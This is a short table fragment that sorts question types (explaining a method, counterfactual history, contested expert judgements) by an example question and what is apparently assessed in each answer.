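| Request to learn or reuse a method | Why is the sum of two odd numbers always even? | Mainly the explanation |
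| Several defensible answers | What if women had flown as US combat pilots in the Second World War? | Reasoning, whichever conclusion it supports |
| No checkable answer, and experts often disagree | Which of these safety proposals is better? | Judgements and written reasons from several experts, reported with their rate of agreement |
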